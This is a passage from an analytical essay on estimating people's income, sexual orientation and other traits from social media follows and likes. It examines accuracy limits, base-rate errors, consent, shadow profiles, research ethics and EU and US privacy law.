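None of the studies described so far measured how a finished model's accuracy fell from year to year. The closest evidence, from Marengo and Settanni's Italian study, is fairly reassuring, because the links between personality and broad topics of page likes were mostly stable over ten years. But links with broad topics should last longer than links with particular pages, and most models use particular pages or accounts.

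Changes in the platforms could matter more. X and TikTok show users many posts from accounts they do not follow, so people can see what interests them without following anyone. Newer users might follow fewer accounts, and longtime users might have less reason to update their lists. It is unclear whether this has made follows less informative, and most research on follows dates from before 2021.

### Why a scale may not travel

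He and Tsvetkova restricted their scale to the United States because spending habits and tastes differ between countries. Following the NFL is very common among Americans but unusual in France, and a chain that sells cheap meals at home may be a treat abroad. The American scale would still produce a score for any French user who follows the brands it includes, and nothing in the score would show that it was meaningless.

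*Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016) presents a model for estimating age from follows and argues that national and linguistic boundaries do not limit it. Unlike tweets, follows can be used without understanding any language. But the model may still be more accurate in some countries than in others, even if it can produce estimates in all of them. Age is also an easier case than status, because age is measured the same way everywhere, while an income that is high in one country may be low in another.

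### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Kosinski and colleagues' AUC for sexual orientation was 0.88 for men but 0.75 for women. They suggest that online behaviour differed more between gay and straight men than between lesbian and straight women. Another possible reason is that the model had fewer examples to learn from, since 2.4% of women were labelled "homosexual", compared with 4.3% of men. Either way, quoting the men's figure for a woman would overstate the accuracy.

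For social class, whether a model misclassifies poorer or richer users more often depends on the label. With labels from neighbourhood income, Levy Abitbol and colleagues' model wrongly placed 40% of low-status users in the high group and 32% of high-status users in the low group. With labels from LinkedIn jobs, it misclassified 27% of low-status users and 30% of high-status users.

The error bars on He and Tsvetkova's scores are wider for lower-status jobs, which is weak evidence that the scores are less precise for people in those jobs. The bars show the uncertainty of the median, which also grows when few users have the job title.

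There is less evidence on ethnicity. Matz and colleagues asked respondents about their gender and ethnicity but reported accuracy only for the whole sample. The study by He and Tsvetkova compared only the average scores of racial groups, which can be the same even when the scores are much more accurate for one group than another.

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' study shows how ethnic bias could enter an income estimate. Their model's inputs included each user's probable ethnicity, which another model had guessed from their tweets. Users who seemed African American had an average income label of £24,944, compared with £32,621 for those who seemed white. The researchers say part of this gap may arise because the ethnicity model relied on language styles associated with lower status. Two people with the same job could therefore receive different income estimates if one writes in a style that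 the model associates with black users.

### A short checklist

Before relying on a reported accuracy, a reader can ask:

- **Who supplied the label?** It could be the person, an official record, a table of averages or a stranger's impression.
- **Would this person have been in the sample?** Compare the number of people at the start and the end, and look for minimum numbers of follows, likes or posts.
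- **What is the majority baseline?** Work it out from the group sizes in the test sample.
- **When and where did the data originate?** Look for a test on newer data from the country in question.
- **How accurate is the model for people like this one?** If the study gives no separate figure for the person's gender, ethnicity or class, the answer is unknown.

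## How often the estimate is right about one person

Suppose a model trained on sound labels, from people much like Dana, puts her in the lower half of American incomes. A reader can roughly estimate the chance that this is true from a reported correlation or AUC, but only by making assumptions about how scores and traits are distributed.

### From a correlation to odds

A coin toss would put Dana in the correct half of the income distribution 50% of the time. To see how much better a score does, assume that score and trait are *jointly normal*. This means that both follow bell curves and that the trait rises steadily with the score, with the same scatter at every level. The chance that a person who scores above the median is really above it is then:

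chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Here arcsin(r) is the angle whose sine is r. The formula comes from treating the trait as a mixture of the score and unrelated noise. On a plot with the score on the horizontal axis and the noise on the vertical axis, both in standard deviations, people form a round cloud, so a slice cut from its centre contains a share of people proportional to its angle.

People with above-median scores fill the right half of the cloud, which spans 180 degrees. If r is 0, the trait is unrelated to the score, and a horizontal line separates people above the trait's median from people below it. The estimate is then right for half of the high scorers. A higher r tilts the line. At r = 0.27 it tilts by 15.7 degrees, so the slice where the estimate is right grows from 90 to 105.7 degrees, or 59% of the right half. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), who credit Dunlap (1994) with extending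 this kind of conversion to correlations, argue that such probabilities make findings easier to interpret.

The table applies the formula to correlations from earlier sections. The last column shows how much knowing the score narrows the spread of likely values:

| Estimate | r | Chance of the correct half | Variation explained | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from followed brands | 0.19 | 56% | 4% | 2% |
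| Income from likes | 0.27 | 59% | 7% | 4% |
| Income from likes and posts | 0.43 | 64% | 18% | 10% |
| Age from likes | 0.75 | 77% | 56% | 34% |

Because the survey behind the figure for followed brands was so small, the true chance could be anywhere between about 51% and 61%.

A score based on likes narrows the range of a person's likely income only slightly. In a hypothetical population, the median income is $40,000 and 90% of people earn between $10,700 and $149,000. For someone with an average score, the 90% range becomes $11,300 to $142,000. For someone who scores one standard deviation above average, the central estimate rises to about $49,600, but the range is still $14,000 to $176,000. An analyst who reports only the $49,600 leaves out how uncertain the estimate is.

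Extreme scores are more informative. With r = 0.27, a person who scores one standard deviation above average has a 61% chance of earning more than the median, and a person who scores two standard deviations above has a 71% chance. But only about one person in 44 scores that high.

By the same formula, placing people in the correct half three times out of four requires a correlation of 0.71, and nine times out of ten requires 0.95. The best correlation Matz and colleagues reached for income was 0.49, combining Facebook data, a full socio-demographic profile and a personality test.

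Real scores may not follow a bell curve. On He and Tsvetkova's brand scale, users range from 7 standard deviations below the average to 2 above it, and the median user scores 0.183. Someone who scores 0.1 is therefore above average but in the lower half. A lopsided scale has little effect on estimates of which half a person is in, since these depend only on rank, but it makes calculations about extreme scores less reliable.

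### Why most people flagged for a rare trait may not have it

Many sensitive traits are much rarer than a below-median income, which half the population has by definition. For these traits, the chance that a label is correct depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the trait.

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski and colleagues' model distinguished gay from heterosexual men with an AUC of 0.88, and 4.3% of the men had the label "homosexual". Suppose someone applies a model with the same AUC to 10,000 men, of whom 430 are gay and 9,570 are heterosexual.

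To count the errors, assume that the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width. The AUC then determines how far apart the curves are. The formula, as given in Quantargo's *d_to_common_language*, a page of software documentation, is:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.88 gives a d of 1.66, at which the curves overlap by about 41%.

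The next step is to choose a cut-off. A cut-off that identifies 80% of the gay men is 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of their curve. It is also 0.82 standard deviations above the centre of the heterosexual men's curve, so 20.6% of heterosexual men score above it too.

The model therefore flags 344 gay men (80% of 430) and about 1,970 heterosexual men (20.6% of 9,570). **Only about 15% of the men it flags are gay.** A seller could still truthfully advertise the model as 79% accurate, because it labels 79% of the 10,000 men correctly. Labeling every man heterosexual would be more accurate, at 95.7%.

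A flag multiplies the odds that a man is gay by about 3.9 (80% divided by 20.6%). The odds start at 1 to 22 and rise to about 1 to 6. The same flag would be right 80% of the time if the two groups were the same size, but 4% of the time if only 1% of the men were gay.

A stricter cut-off makes each flag more reliable but misses more people:

| Share of gay men caught | Gay men flagged | Heterosexual men flagged | Share of flagged men who are gay |
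|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 344 | 1,970 | 15% |
| 50% | 215 | 460 | 32% |
| 20% | 86 | 59 | 59% |
| 10% | 43 | 16 | 73% |

With the cut-off that catches 20% of the gay men, the model misses 344 of the 430, and about four in ten of its flags are still wrong. The bottom rows also rely most on the assumption that scores follow bell curves, because they depend on the few heterosexual men with the most unusual likes. In the 20% row, that assumption puts 0.6% of heterosexual men above the cut-off. If the true figure were 1%, there would be 96 wrong flags instead of 59, and fewer than half of the flagged men would be gay.

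Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions, even if incorrect, could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or life. At the loosest cut-off in the table, most of the men put at risk would be heterosexual.

### Why group averages work better

The brand scores matched the average salaries of 50 jobs (0.673) much better than they matched individual incomes (0.188), mainly because each job title pooled about 840 users on average.

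Suppose that lawyers score 0.2 standard deviations higher than cooks on average, where the standard deviation is that of scores within each job. A randomly chosen lawyer would outscore a randomly chosen cook only 56% of the time. In a comparison of 25 lawyers with 25 cooks, the lawyers would have the higher average 76% of the time. With 100 people from each job this rises to 92%, and with 840 to more than 99.99%, although the score remains just as poor a guide to any one person.

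The job-title test compared the scores with average salaries, so averaging also removed differences in income between people in the same job, such as lawyers. He and Tsvetkova also tried to include jobs from all nine levels of the British occupational classification, and a correlation tends to be higher when the cases cover a wide range. The correlation of 0.673 therefore shows how well the scale ranks a varied set of jobs, not how well it ranks the people in them.

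A researcher could reasonably use such scores to compare the status of two newspapers' audiences, or to test whether high and low scorers discuss different topics. Each group needs enough people for individual errors to cancel out. The job titles averaged 840 users, but He and Tsvetkova kept titles with as few as ten. The scores cannot justify deciding whether one cook can afford an apartment, because a single person's score has no others to offset its error.

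Averaging over a large group does not remove errors that its members share. If cooks follow restaurant chains for professional reasons and those chains have low scores, the average for cooks will be too low however many of them the analyst includes. A large sample would also make this average look precise. Anyone comparing two groups should therefore ask whether the groups might follow brands for different reasons.

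### Would better models help?

AI has improved greatly since most of these studies, but research on predicting life outcomes, such as school grades or evictions, gives reasons to doubt that a better model would solve the problem.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which 160 teams predicted six outcomes for families with a child born in a large American city around 2000, measured when the child was 15. The teams used 12,942 variables that researchers had collected on each of 4,242 families between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers tested the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld from the teams.

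The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. For grades, that is a correlation of about 0.45, or a 65% chance of placing a child in the correct half of the grade distribution. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and a few families were hard for every team to predict, so a different technique would probably not have helped much.

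Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain this by splitting the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

*Irreducible error* is the variation among people who look identical in the data. *Learning error* is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. More training examples or a better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

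Dana belongs to the group of people who follow the same three accounts and no others. Given only those follows, the best possible estimate of her income is the group's average. If some members are students and others are surgeons, even a perfect model would give them all the same estimate. More accurate estimates would require other information about each person.

With more variables, fewer people look identical in the data, so irreducible error falls. But the model then has fewer examples of each kind of person to learn from, so learning error may rise.

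Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the study to find out where irreducible error comes from. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a grade average of 1.75, although the best model had predicted 3.15. He attended an online school and had spent that term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended this, and his grades recovered. The surveys had stopped when he was nine, so no algorithm could have found any of this in the data.

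Events of that kind matter less when estimating someone's current income. But Lundberg and colleagues also identify two sources of error that apply to follows: relevant facts that are unmeasured, such as a person's job, and facts measured too coarsely. A follow shows that Dana is interested in a discount store, but not whether she shops there every week or wants one coupon.

A later study of the same families weakens He and Tsvetkova's suggestion that natural limits on prediction partly explain their results for individuals. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, applied thousands of models to each of 484 outcomes. The models explained a median of only 3% of the variation across outcomes, but 53% of the variation in household income. The income result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73,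 or a 76% chance of placing a household in the correct half of the income distribution.

Income is therefore fairly predictable from good data, even six years ahead. Unlike follows and likes, the surveys had already directly recorded the families' income, education and employment, and past income usually predicts later income well.

Cantrell and colleagues also found that scales combining several survey questions were easier to predict than single answers, probably because errors in the answers partly cancel out. Scores for overall status might therefore be more accurate than scores for income alone. But the gain was small. The median share of variation explained was 6% for the scales and 2% for the other outcomes.

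Pial, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks*, used a much larger dataset, Dutch official records linking some 17 million people to their relatives, housemates, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. They summarised each person's position in this network as 128 numbers and used these to predict income two to seven years later. The predictions explained between 21% and 26% of the variation in the logarithm of gross income. This corresponds to a 65% to 67% chance of placing a person in the correct half of the income distribution, which is better than likes but still wrong for about one person in three. Accuracy also varied by trait, with an AUC above 0.8 for identifying as Turkish but close to 0.5 for taking medication for anxiety or depression.

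*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested modern methods. The 147 participants worked in teams to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years, and some teams had official records on about six million people. When the best model using those records predicted that someone would have a child, it was right 55% of the time, compared with a base rate of 15%. It missed 36% of the people who did have a child.

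A large language model and another neural network, both trained on people's life histories, did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees. Training on more than about 100,000 people brought little further improvement. Chance limited accuracy, since couples trying for a child cannot know when they will conceive. In simulations by Sivak and colleagues, however, this kind of chance explained only part of the shortfall.

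The best model based on a survey of 1,382 people was more accurate than the best model based on the official records when both made predictions for the same respondents. Much of the survey model's advantage came from a question about whether people intended to have children.

Better models may still reduce learning error. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) suggest that conventional methods may lose accuracy by ignoring the order of events in a person's life, and they adapted a 24-billion-parameter language model to use that order. Richer data can also help, as *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) found using essays by people born in Britain in 1958. But an essay contains much more information about its writer than a list of the brands they follow.

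### When a small advantage is enough

Advertisers could reply that this matters little, because they only need to do better than chance across a large audience and don't need to be right about Dana. Matz and colleagues make this argument about their own model.

Suppose a company wants to reach the top tenth of earners and uses a score that has a correlation of 0.27 with income. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, about 20% of the people in the top-scoring tenth are also in the top-earning tenth. About four out of five people the company selects are therefore not top earners, but it still reaches about twice as many top earners as it would by choosing the same number of people at random.

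Suppose showing the advertisement costs 1.5 cents per person, one high earner in 500 buys the product, nobody else does, and each sale brings in $50 before advertising costs. If the company shows the advertisement to a million people at random, it reaches 100,000 high earners and spends $15,000 to bring in $10,000, a loss of $5,000. If it uses the weak score to choose the million people, it reaches 200,000 high earners and brings in $20,000 for the same spending, a profit of $5,000.

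Low accuracy therefore does not stop companies from profiling people. For the same reason, lenders could profit from aiming expensive payday loans at people who seem poor, a use that Matz and colleagues also warn about.

The calculation works for the advertiser because each mistake costs it only 1.5 cents and its gains and losses add up across a million people. A landlord who used the same score to reject tenants might also profit on average, but each wrongly rejected tenant would lose a home and gain nothing from the correct decisions about others. For such decisions, the relevant figure is the chance of being right about one person, which for income is 59% with likes alone.

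## Whether people agreed to be read this way

Dana followed a discount store to get its coupons. If an analyst uses that follow to estimate her income, she could object that she never agreed to this, even if the estimate is right. Her argument has three premises:

1. She followed the store for a purpose of her own, which had nothing to do with revealing her income.
2. The estimate contains information that she did not give.
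3. Consent covers only what a person could foresee when giving it.

If all three are true, people did not consent to the estimate by following the store. Income is a good test case because many people keep it to themselves. Matz and colleagues note that fewer than 10% of online daters state their income, and that people in the United States rarely discuss their salaries with friends or co-workers.

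### Whether a public follow is open to any use

One objection is that Dana's purpose doesn't matter because her follows on X are public, so anyone may draw conclusions from them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the best-known reply to this kind of objection in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under her theory of *contextual integrity*, each social setting has norms about how information should move. These norms depend on the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and on the terms under which it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Users of X may expect other people to glance at their follows, but a company that collects millions of follow lists and sells income estimates to landlords changes the recipient, the type of information and the terms.

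Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply where norms are unsettled, as they are on X. The company openly supplies public data to outside developers, so someone could defend bulk collection as now normal there. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice must also serve people's interests and the purposes of the setting. That requirement seems to rule out the landlord's use, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it rules out academic research on inequality.

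He and Tsvetkova argue that follows are too hard to see to be useful for showing off. If they are right, it is also harder to claim that users have put their follows on display. Users may not have much choice about leaving the list open either, since anyone on X who wants public posts has to accept public follows.

### Whether an estimate is just an ordinary judgement

Another objection is that people have always judged each other's class by clothes, accents and tastes, without asking permission. A neighbour who sees Dana carrying discount-store bags may conclude that she is short of money. By this argument, the analyst has likewise only drawn a conclusion from what she left visible.

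The usual reply is that automated estimates differ from a neighbour's in scale, secrecy and permanence. In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) accepts that bank advisers and recruiters relied on stereotypes long before computers did, but argues that the owner of a predictive model can now apply it to millions of people at almost no extra cost.

Scale makes mistakes harder to escape, though it doesn't by itself make a harmless judgement harmful. Landlords have different prejudices, so a tenant misjudged by one can try another. If all landlords buy scores from the same company, the tenant will face the same mistake everywhere.

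People can't correct an estimate they don't know about. Dana may notice her neighbour looking at her shopping bags and explain that she works in the store's head office, but she might not know that a company had misjudged her income from her Facebook profile. According to Matz and colleagues, companies in most of the world, including the United States, could make such predictions without users' knowledge.

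The neighbour will probably change their mind when Dana buys a new car, but a company can keep a score for years and pass it to people who don't know how old it is.

A company could answer some of these complaints by showing people their scores, correcting errors and deleting old data. Comparing the scores to everyday judgements is still a weak defence, because people object when a landlord rejects a tenant over an accent, even though people have long judged each other by accent.

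Income estimates based on likes are weak and usually reveal very little about a person, but likes predict ethnicity and party preference much better. Even an estimate that reveals nothing can do harm, for example if a landlord wrongly rejects a tenant because of it.

### What a person could foresee

The best evidence for the third premise is how odd some of the clues are. Hardly anyone who liked "Curly Fries" could have foreseen that a model would treat it as a sign of intelligence. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people also struggled to anticipate what a language model could infer from their writing.

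As stated, though, the premise is too strict. Patients consent to operations without foreseeing every complication, and volunteers donate tissue for medical studies that nobody has designed yet. They agree to a kind of use, within limits that someone has explained to them. A more defensible premise is that consent covers the kinds of use people know about or could reasonably expect.

Dana's argument still holds after this change. X's notice about the traits it infers gives users some warning of what X itself does, but it doesn't cover income or what an unrelated analyst might infer.

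Fuller notices are unlikely to solve the problem, as Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum explain in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). A notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, while a complete one is too long and complicated for most people. The company may also not know what to write, because people often analyse large datasets to find connections that nobody expected.

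People may come to expect these inferences as they learn more about them, but expecting an inference does not necessarily mean agreeing to it. Consent also requires a realistic way to refuse. Matz and colleagues warn that job applicants might feel pressure to tick a box allowing an employer to process their data, even if they find this invasive.

The argument therefore mostly succeeds in showing that following an account is not consent to an income estimate. But this doesn't prove that making the estimate is wrong. Journalists and government statisticians often use information about people without their consent, sometimes for good reasons. An analyst who lacks consent needs another justification, such as a public benefit with little risk to the people involved.

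### The accuracy dilemma

A correct inference can expose something a person chose not to share, and a wrong one misrepresents them. A more accurate model makes fewer wrong inferences but exposes more people. In the earlier example of 10,000 men, most of those the model flagged as gay were heterosexual. A perfect model would flag no heterosexual men, but it would expose all 430 gay men.

People may also have to give up privacy to correct a wrong inference. Dana might have to show her payslips to prove that she isn't poor. If a model wrongly labels a man gay, he can only correct the label by discussing his sexual orientation, which he may consider private.

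Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that an organisation should have to justify a high-risk inference before drawing it. The organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision and whether the method is reliable. People could then challenge inferences they consider unreasonable.

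A landlord who used likes to estimate income would have trouble meeting the reliability requirement. An accurate model of sexual orientation might meet it, so only the requirement that the data and the inference be acceptable for the purpose could protect people. Whether they are acceptable is a moral judgement that better statistics can't settle.

Mühlhoff wants stronger protection. He argues that a prediction, accurate or not, violates a person's *predictive privacy* if somebody makes it without the person's knowledge or against their will, and if it could lead to unequal treatment. He supports this with what he calls the *prediction gap*. Statistics can show that smokers get cancer more often than other people, but treating one smoker as a likely cancer patient means betting on a single case.

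Doctors and insurers have good reasons to act on probabilities about individuals, so doing so can't always be wrong, though analysts often hide the uncertainty by reporting only the most likely answer. Mühlhoff's definition also covers some uses that many people would welcome. A charity that used follows to find poor families and secretly send them food vouchers would be treating people unequally without their knowledge. The definition doesn't consider whether the treatment leaves people worse off, which seems important.

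### How people react to inferences about themselves

These arguments rely on assumptions about what people mind, and there is some evidence on this. Monteiro and colleagues studied 18 American adults who regularly used ChatGPT. Participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool. It used a language model to infer things they had not stated and linked each inference to the messages behind it.

The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Participants chose one inference that stood out to them in each category, and the tool added the one it ranked as most sensitive among the rest of that category. This produced 12 inferences for each participant except one, who had 11, for a total of 215. Participants rated each inference on scales from 1 to 5, then discussed their reactions in an interview.

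The 18 participants reported an average comfort of about 4 and much more interest than distress, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was 3.17 for the 12 inferences that participants found intrusive but unsurprising, and 1.74 for the 23 they found intrusive and surprising. This somewhat supports the premise about foresight, since people seem to mind an intrusion more when they didn't expect it.

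The study also found that both accurate and inaccurate inferences made participants uncomfortable, but inaccurate ones did so more often. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they considered inaccurate (about two thirds) and 15 of the 166 they considered accurate (9%).

Some of the wrong inferences came from material that wasn't about the participant, such as a job description pasted into a chat. The accurate inferences that made participants uncomfortable tended to concern emotional topics, unpublished work or aspects of identity that could lead to discrimination. One participant called an inference related to gender identity "a little bit of a violation".

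Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what:

| Use of the inference | All inferences | Inferences about interests | Inferences about relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools personalise actions they take for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

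Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with the other companies. This fits Nissenbaum's theory, in which sharing the same information can be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. However, each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show which mattered more.

The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. People willing to upload their chat histories may also be less worried about privacy than others. The participants had typed the underlying information into ChatGPT themselves, while Dana has never dealt with the analyst who estimates her income. Her situation is closer to the bottom two rows of the table than to the first, but the study did not test inferences from follows or likes.

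### Why refusing does not protect one person

A person who refuses to let an analyst use their data to build an income model gets almost no protection from it, because leaving one person out of the training data barely changes the model. The analyst can fit it to a few thousand volunteers who share their follows and incomes, then apply it to anyone whose follows are visible, including people who refused.

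Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for the way information that a few people volunteer can reveal the same information about the many who withhold it. Mühlhoff points out that on Facebook, which had more than two billion users, even a small percentage who stated their sexual orientation would provide several million training examples. He concludes that users who consent to share such data are also deciding for other people. Removing names from the training data doesn't prevent this, because a model can learn which likes go with which trait without them.

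The argument is limited because volunteers may differ from people who keep a trait private. For example, openly gay men may differ from men who hide their orientation. The model can still score people who withhold the trait, but the accuracy of those scores is hard to check.

Dana could instead protect her account so that the analyst can't see her follows. Even then, her friends might give away information about her.

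### Shadow profiles

A *shadow profile* contains information about a person that they did not give to the platform. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) distinguishes *partial* shadow profiles, which cover what a platform's users chose not to share, from *full* ones, which cover people who have no account.

The issue attracted attention in 2013, when a software bug revealed that Facebook had been collecting email addresses and phone numbers from its users' contact lists. According to Sarigol and colleagues, Facebook officials said that this was not a privacy breach because members had submitted the data voluntarily, but the details those members submitted were other people's.

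Those were contact details. Sarigol and colleagues tested whether a platform could also infer traits, using data from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. The Internet Archive had saved Friendster's public pages before the site closed. The researchers analysed 3,431,335 public profiles with about 11 million friendships between them. Some users had stated whether they were interested in dating men, women or both.

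The researchers hid some of these answers and trained a model to predict them from people up to three friendship links away. This can work because people often befriend others of the same orientation. When the model labelled a woman homosexual, it was right up to 60% of the time, although only about 2% of users were homosexual women. But it identified only 2% to 4% of these women.

Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested predictions about people without accounts. Non-users have no profiles to check predictions against, so he treated people who had not yet joined Friendster as non-users and predicted their sexual orientation and relationship status from their friends who had already joined. He then compared the predictions with what those people stated after joining. The data covered Friendster's first 20 million users, about three million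 of whom had public information, according to Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*.

The predictions became more accurate as the network grew and as more of its users shared their contact lists. Each effect also amplified the other. For example, if a non-user has ten friends, 20% of them have joined, and 20% of those who joined share their contacts, an average of 0.4 friends reveal their connection to the non-user. If both percentages double to 40%, the average quadruples to 1.6.

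Garcia calls the evidence robust, and it convincingly shows what was possible on Friendster. But everyone in the test eventually joined and published a profile, and people who never join may be harder to predict. Garcia also acknowledges in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* that the study doesn't show that platforms actually build profiles of people who haven't joined. He used only basic public information, so a platform with more data might have made more accurate predictions.

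Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used members' contacts to predict whether two non-members knew each other. Garcia, Goel and colleagues, in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, predicted where people lived before they joined Twitter. They started with 1,017 users and 68,447 of the people who exchanged replies with them, and their predictions were far better than those of a simple comparison model.

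All these methods rely on connections between people. They would not work with brand follows alone, because someone without an X account doesn't follow any brands there. But information from Dana's friends could supplement her three follows, or replace them if she hid her list.

Other people's choices sometimes expose a person's data directly, so an analyst doesn't need to predict it. The British company Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook data through an app that collected information about the people who installed it and about their friends, who had not agreed to share their data with the app. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* estimates that 270,000 installations exposed 68 million American profiles, or about 250 per installation.

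### Research without the users' consent

Academic researchers have handled consent in different ways. Matz and colleagues told participants exactly what data they would be sharing, asked for their consent, and had approval from a University of Cambridge ethics committee. In another study, He and Tsvetkova estimated the socioeconomic status of about 3.5 million Twitter users without asking them.

In the February 2023 preprint of the brand study, He and Tsvetkova state in one sentence that a university review board had approved the data collection and research. They also mention that linking survey answers to Twitter profiles would raise ethical issues. The main text doesn't discuss privacy, whether users would have agreed to the scoring, or the fact that the check against political ideology meant estimating a second sensitive trait for many of the same users.

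This approach is not unusual for research on public data. In the United States, the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on human-subjects research, exempts some studies that use publicly available information. For other studies, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm people's rights or welfare. He and Tsvetkova worked in London, where other rules apply, but similar reasoning supports their study. Asking 3.5 million people for permission would hardly have been practical, and the paper reports results for brands and groups rather than named users.

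This reasoning is weak because it focuses on the data researchers collect. An income estimate is not public, even though the follows used to infer it may be. The Common Rule also covers research that "generates" identifiable private information, which could arguably include a status score attached to a username. *Privacy in Public?* (2023) lists inferring behaviour as a common use of identifiable data in social media research, along with singling out individual users and quoting posts as examples. Inference goes further than quoting what a user chose to write, because it adds information the user never wrote.

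He and Tsvetkova have a good argument based on public benefit. They want to help researchers understand how inequality persists in daily life, and existing data on individuals are scarce and often proprietary. This is a reasonable justification for calculating group averages, but a weaker one for keeping scores linked to usernames afterward or sharing them. Their paper would have been more convincing on this point if it had explained how they stored the scores and who could see them.

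The volunteers in the income study by Matz and colleagues agreed to share their own data, but the researchers point out that any company with similar data and reasonable technical skills could replicate the approach. An ethics board that only checks whether the volunteers consented will overlook the people to whom somebody may later apply the model. The board could also ask what the model would reveal about these people and whether the researchers plan to release it.

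## Which laws and platform rules cover an inferred trait

Suppose a company uses Dana's follows on X to calculate two scores, one for the chance that she is a lesbian and one for her socioeconomic status. Both scores come from the same three follows, but privacy laws in Europe and the United States generally protect her much better against the first than against the second:

| Rules | Sexual orientation score | SES score |
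|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Prohibited unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent | Allowed if the company has an ordinary legal basis |
| EU law on online advertising | Platforms may not use it to target advertisements, even with consent | Platforms may use it for adults, within the limits of data protection law |
| EU law on AI | No specific ban on inferring it from follows | No ban on the score, but a ban on AI that harmfully exploits a person's economic situation |
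| California privacy law | Sensitive personal information | Personal information |
| US credit-reporting law | Applies if someone supplies it for decisions about credit, jobs or housing | The same |
| X's rules for developers | Banned | Banned if it indicates a negative financial status |

### What the GDPR requires for each score

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) applies to organisations in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Someone who looks through a friend's follows out of private curiosity is exempt.

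The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including opinions and assessments, so a score attached to Dana's username is *personal data* even if it is wrong. Calculating either score is also *profiling*, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their "economic situation".

An organisation needs a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or *legitimate interests*. The latter does not require the person's agreement. Article 9 also prohibits processing *special category data* unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. Special category data include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation.

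Income, education, occupation and social class are not on the Article 9 list, so the company could try to justify Dana's SES score by its legitimate interests. But it would need an Article 9 exception for the orientation score.

Legitimate interests are still a demanding legal basis. In a 2023 case about Facebook, summarised in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, the EU's highest court set three conditions for using this basis. The company must tell users what interest it pursues, process only the data strictly necessary for it, and show that users' interests and rights do not outweigh it. A company that scores Dana without telling her would fail the first condition. Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital*, note that an organisation often has no practical way to inform people it has no relationship with. An outside analyst who collects follow lists has the same difficulty.

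Dana also has rights over both scores. She can ask the company for a copy of her data, object to its use for direct marketing, and demand the correction of inaccurate data. It is less clear when an estimate counts as inaccurate. If the company records a 59% chance that Dana earns less than the median, payslips showing that she earns more would not necessarily prove the 59% wrong.

Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that sells SES scores can't always avoid responsibility by pointing out that its customers make the final decision.

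Researchers have more freedom, because the GDPR lets EU or national law permit research on special category data with safeguards. He and Tsvetkova scored American Twitter users but were based in London, so they worked under the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR, which has a similar list of special categories. Their status scores were ordinary personal data, but the ideology scores they used as a check concerned political opinions, so those needed the research exception or another one.

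### Data that reveal a trait indirectly

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called the OT case, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument similar to one the company could make, that a list of follows contains nothing about Dana's sexual orientation.

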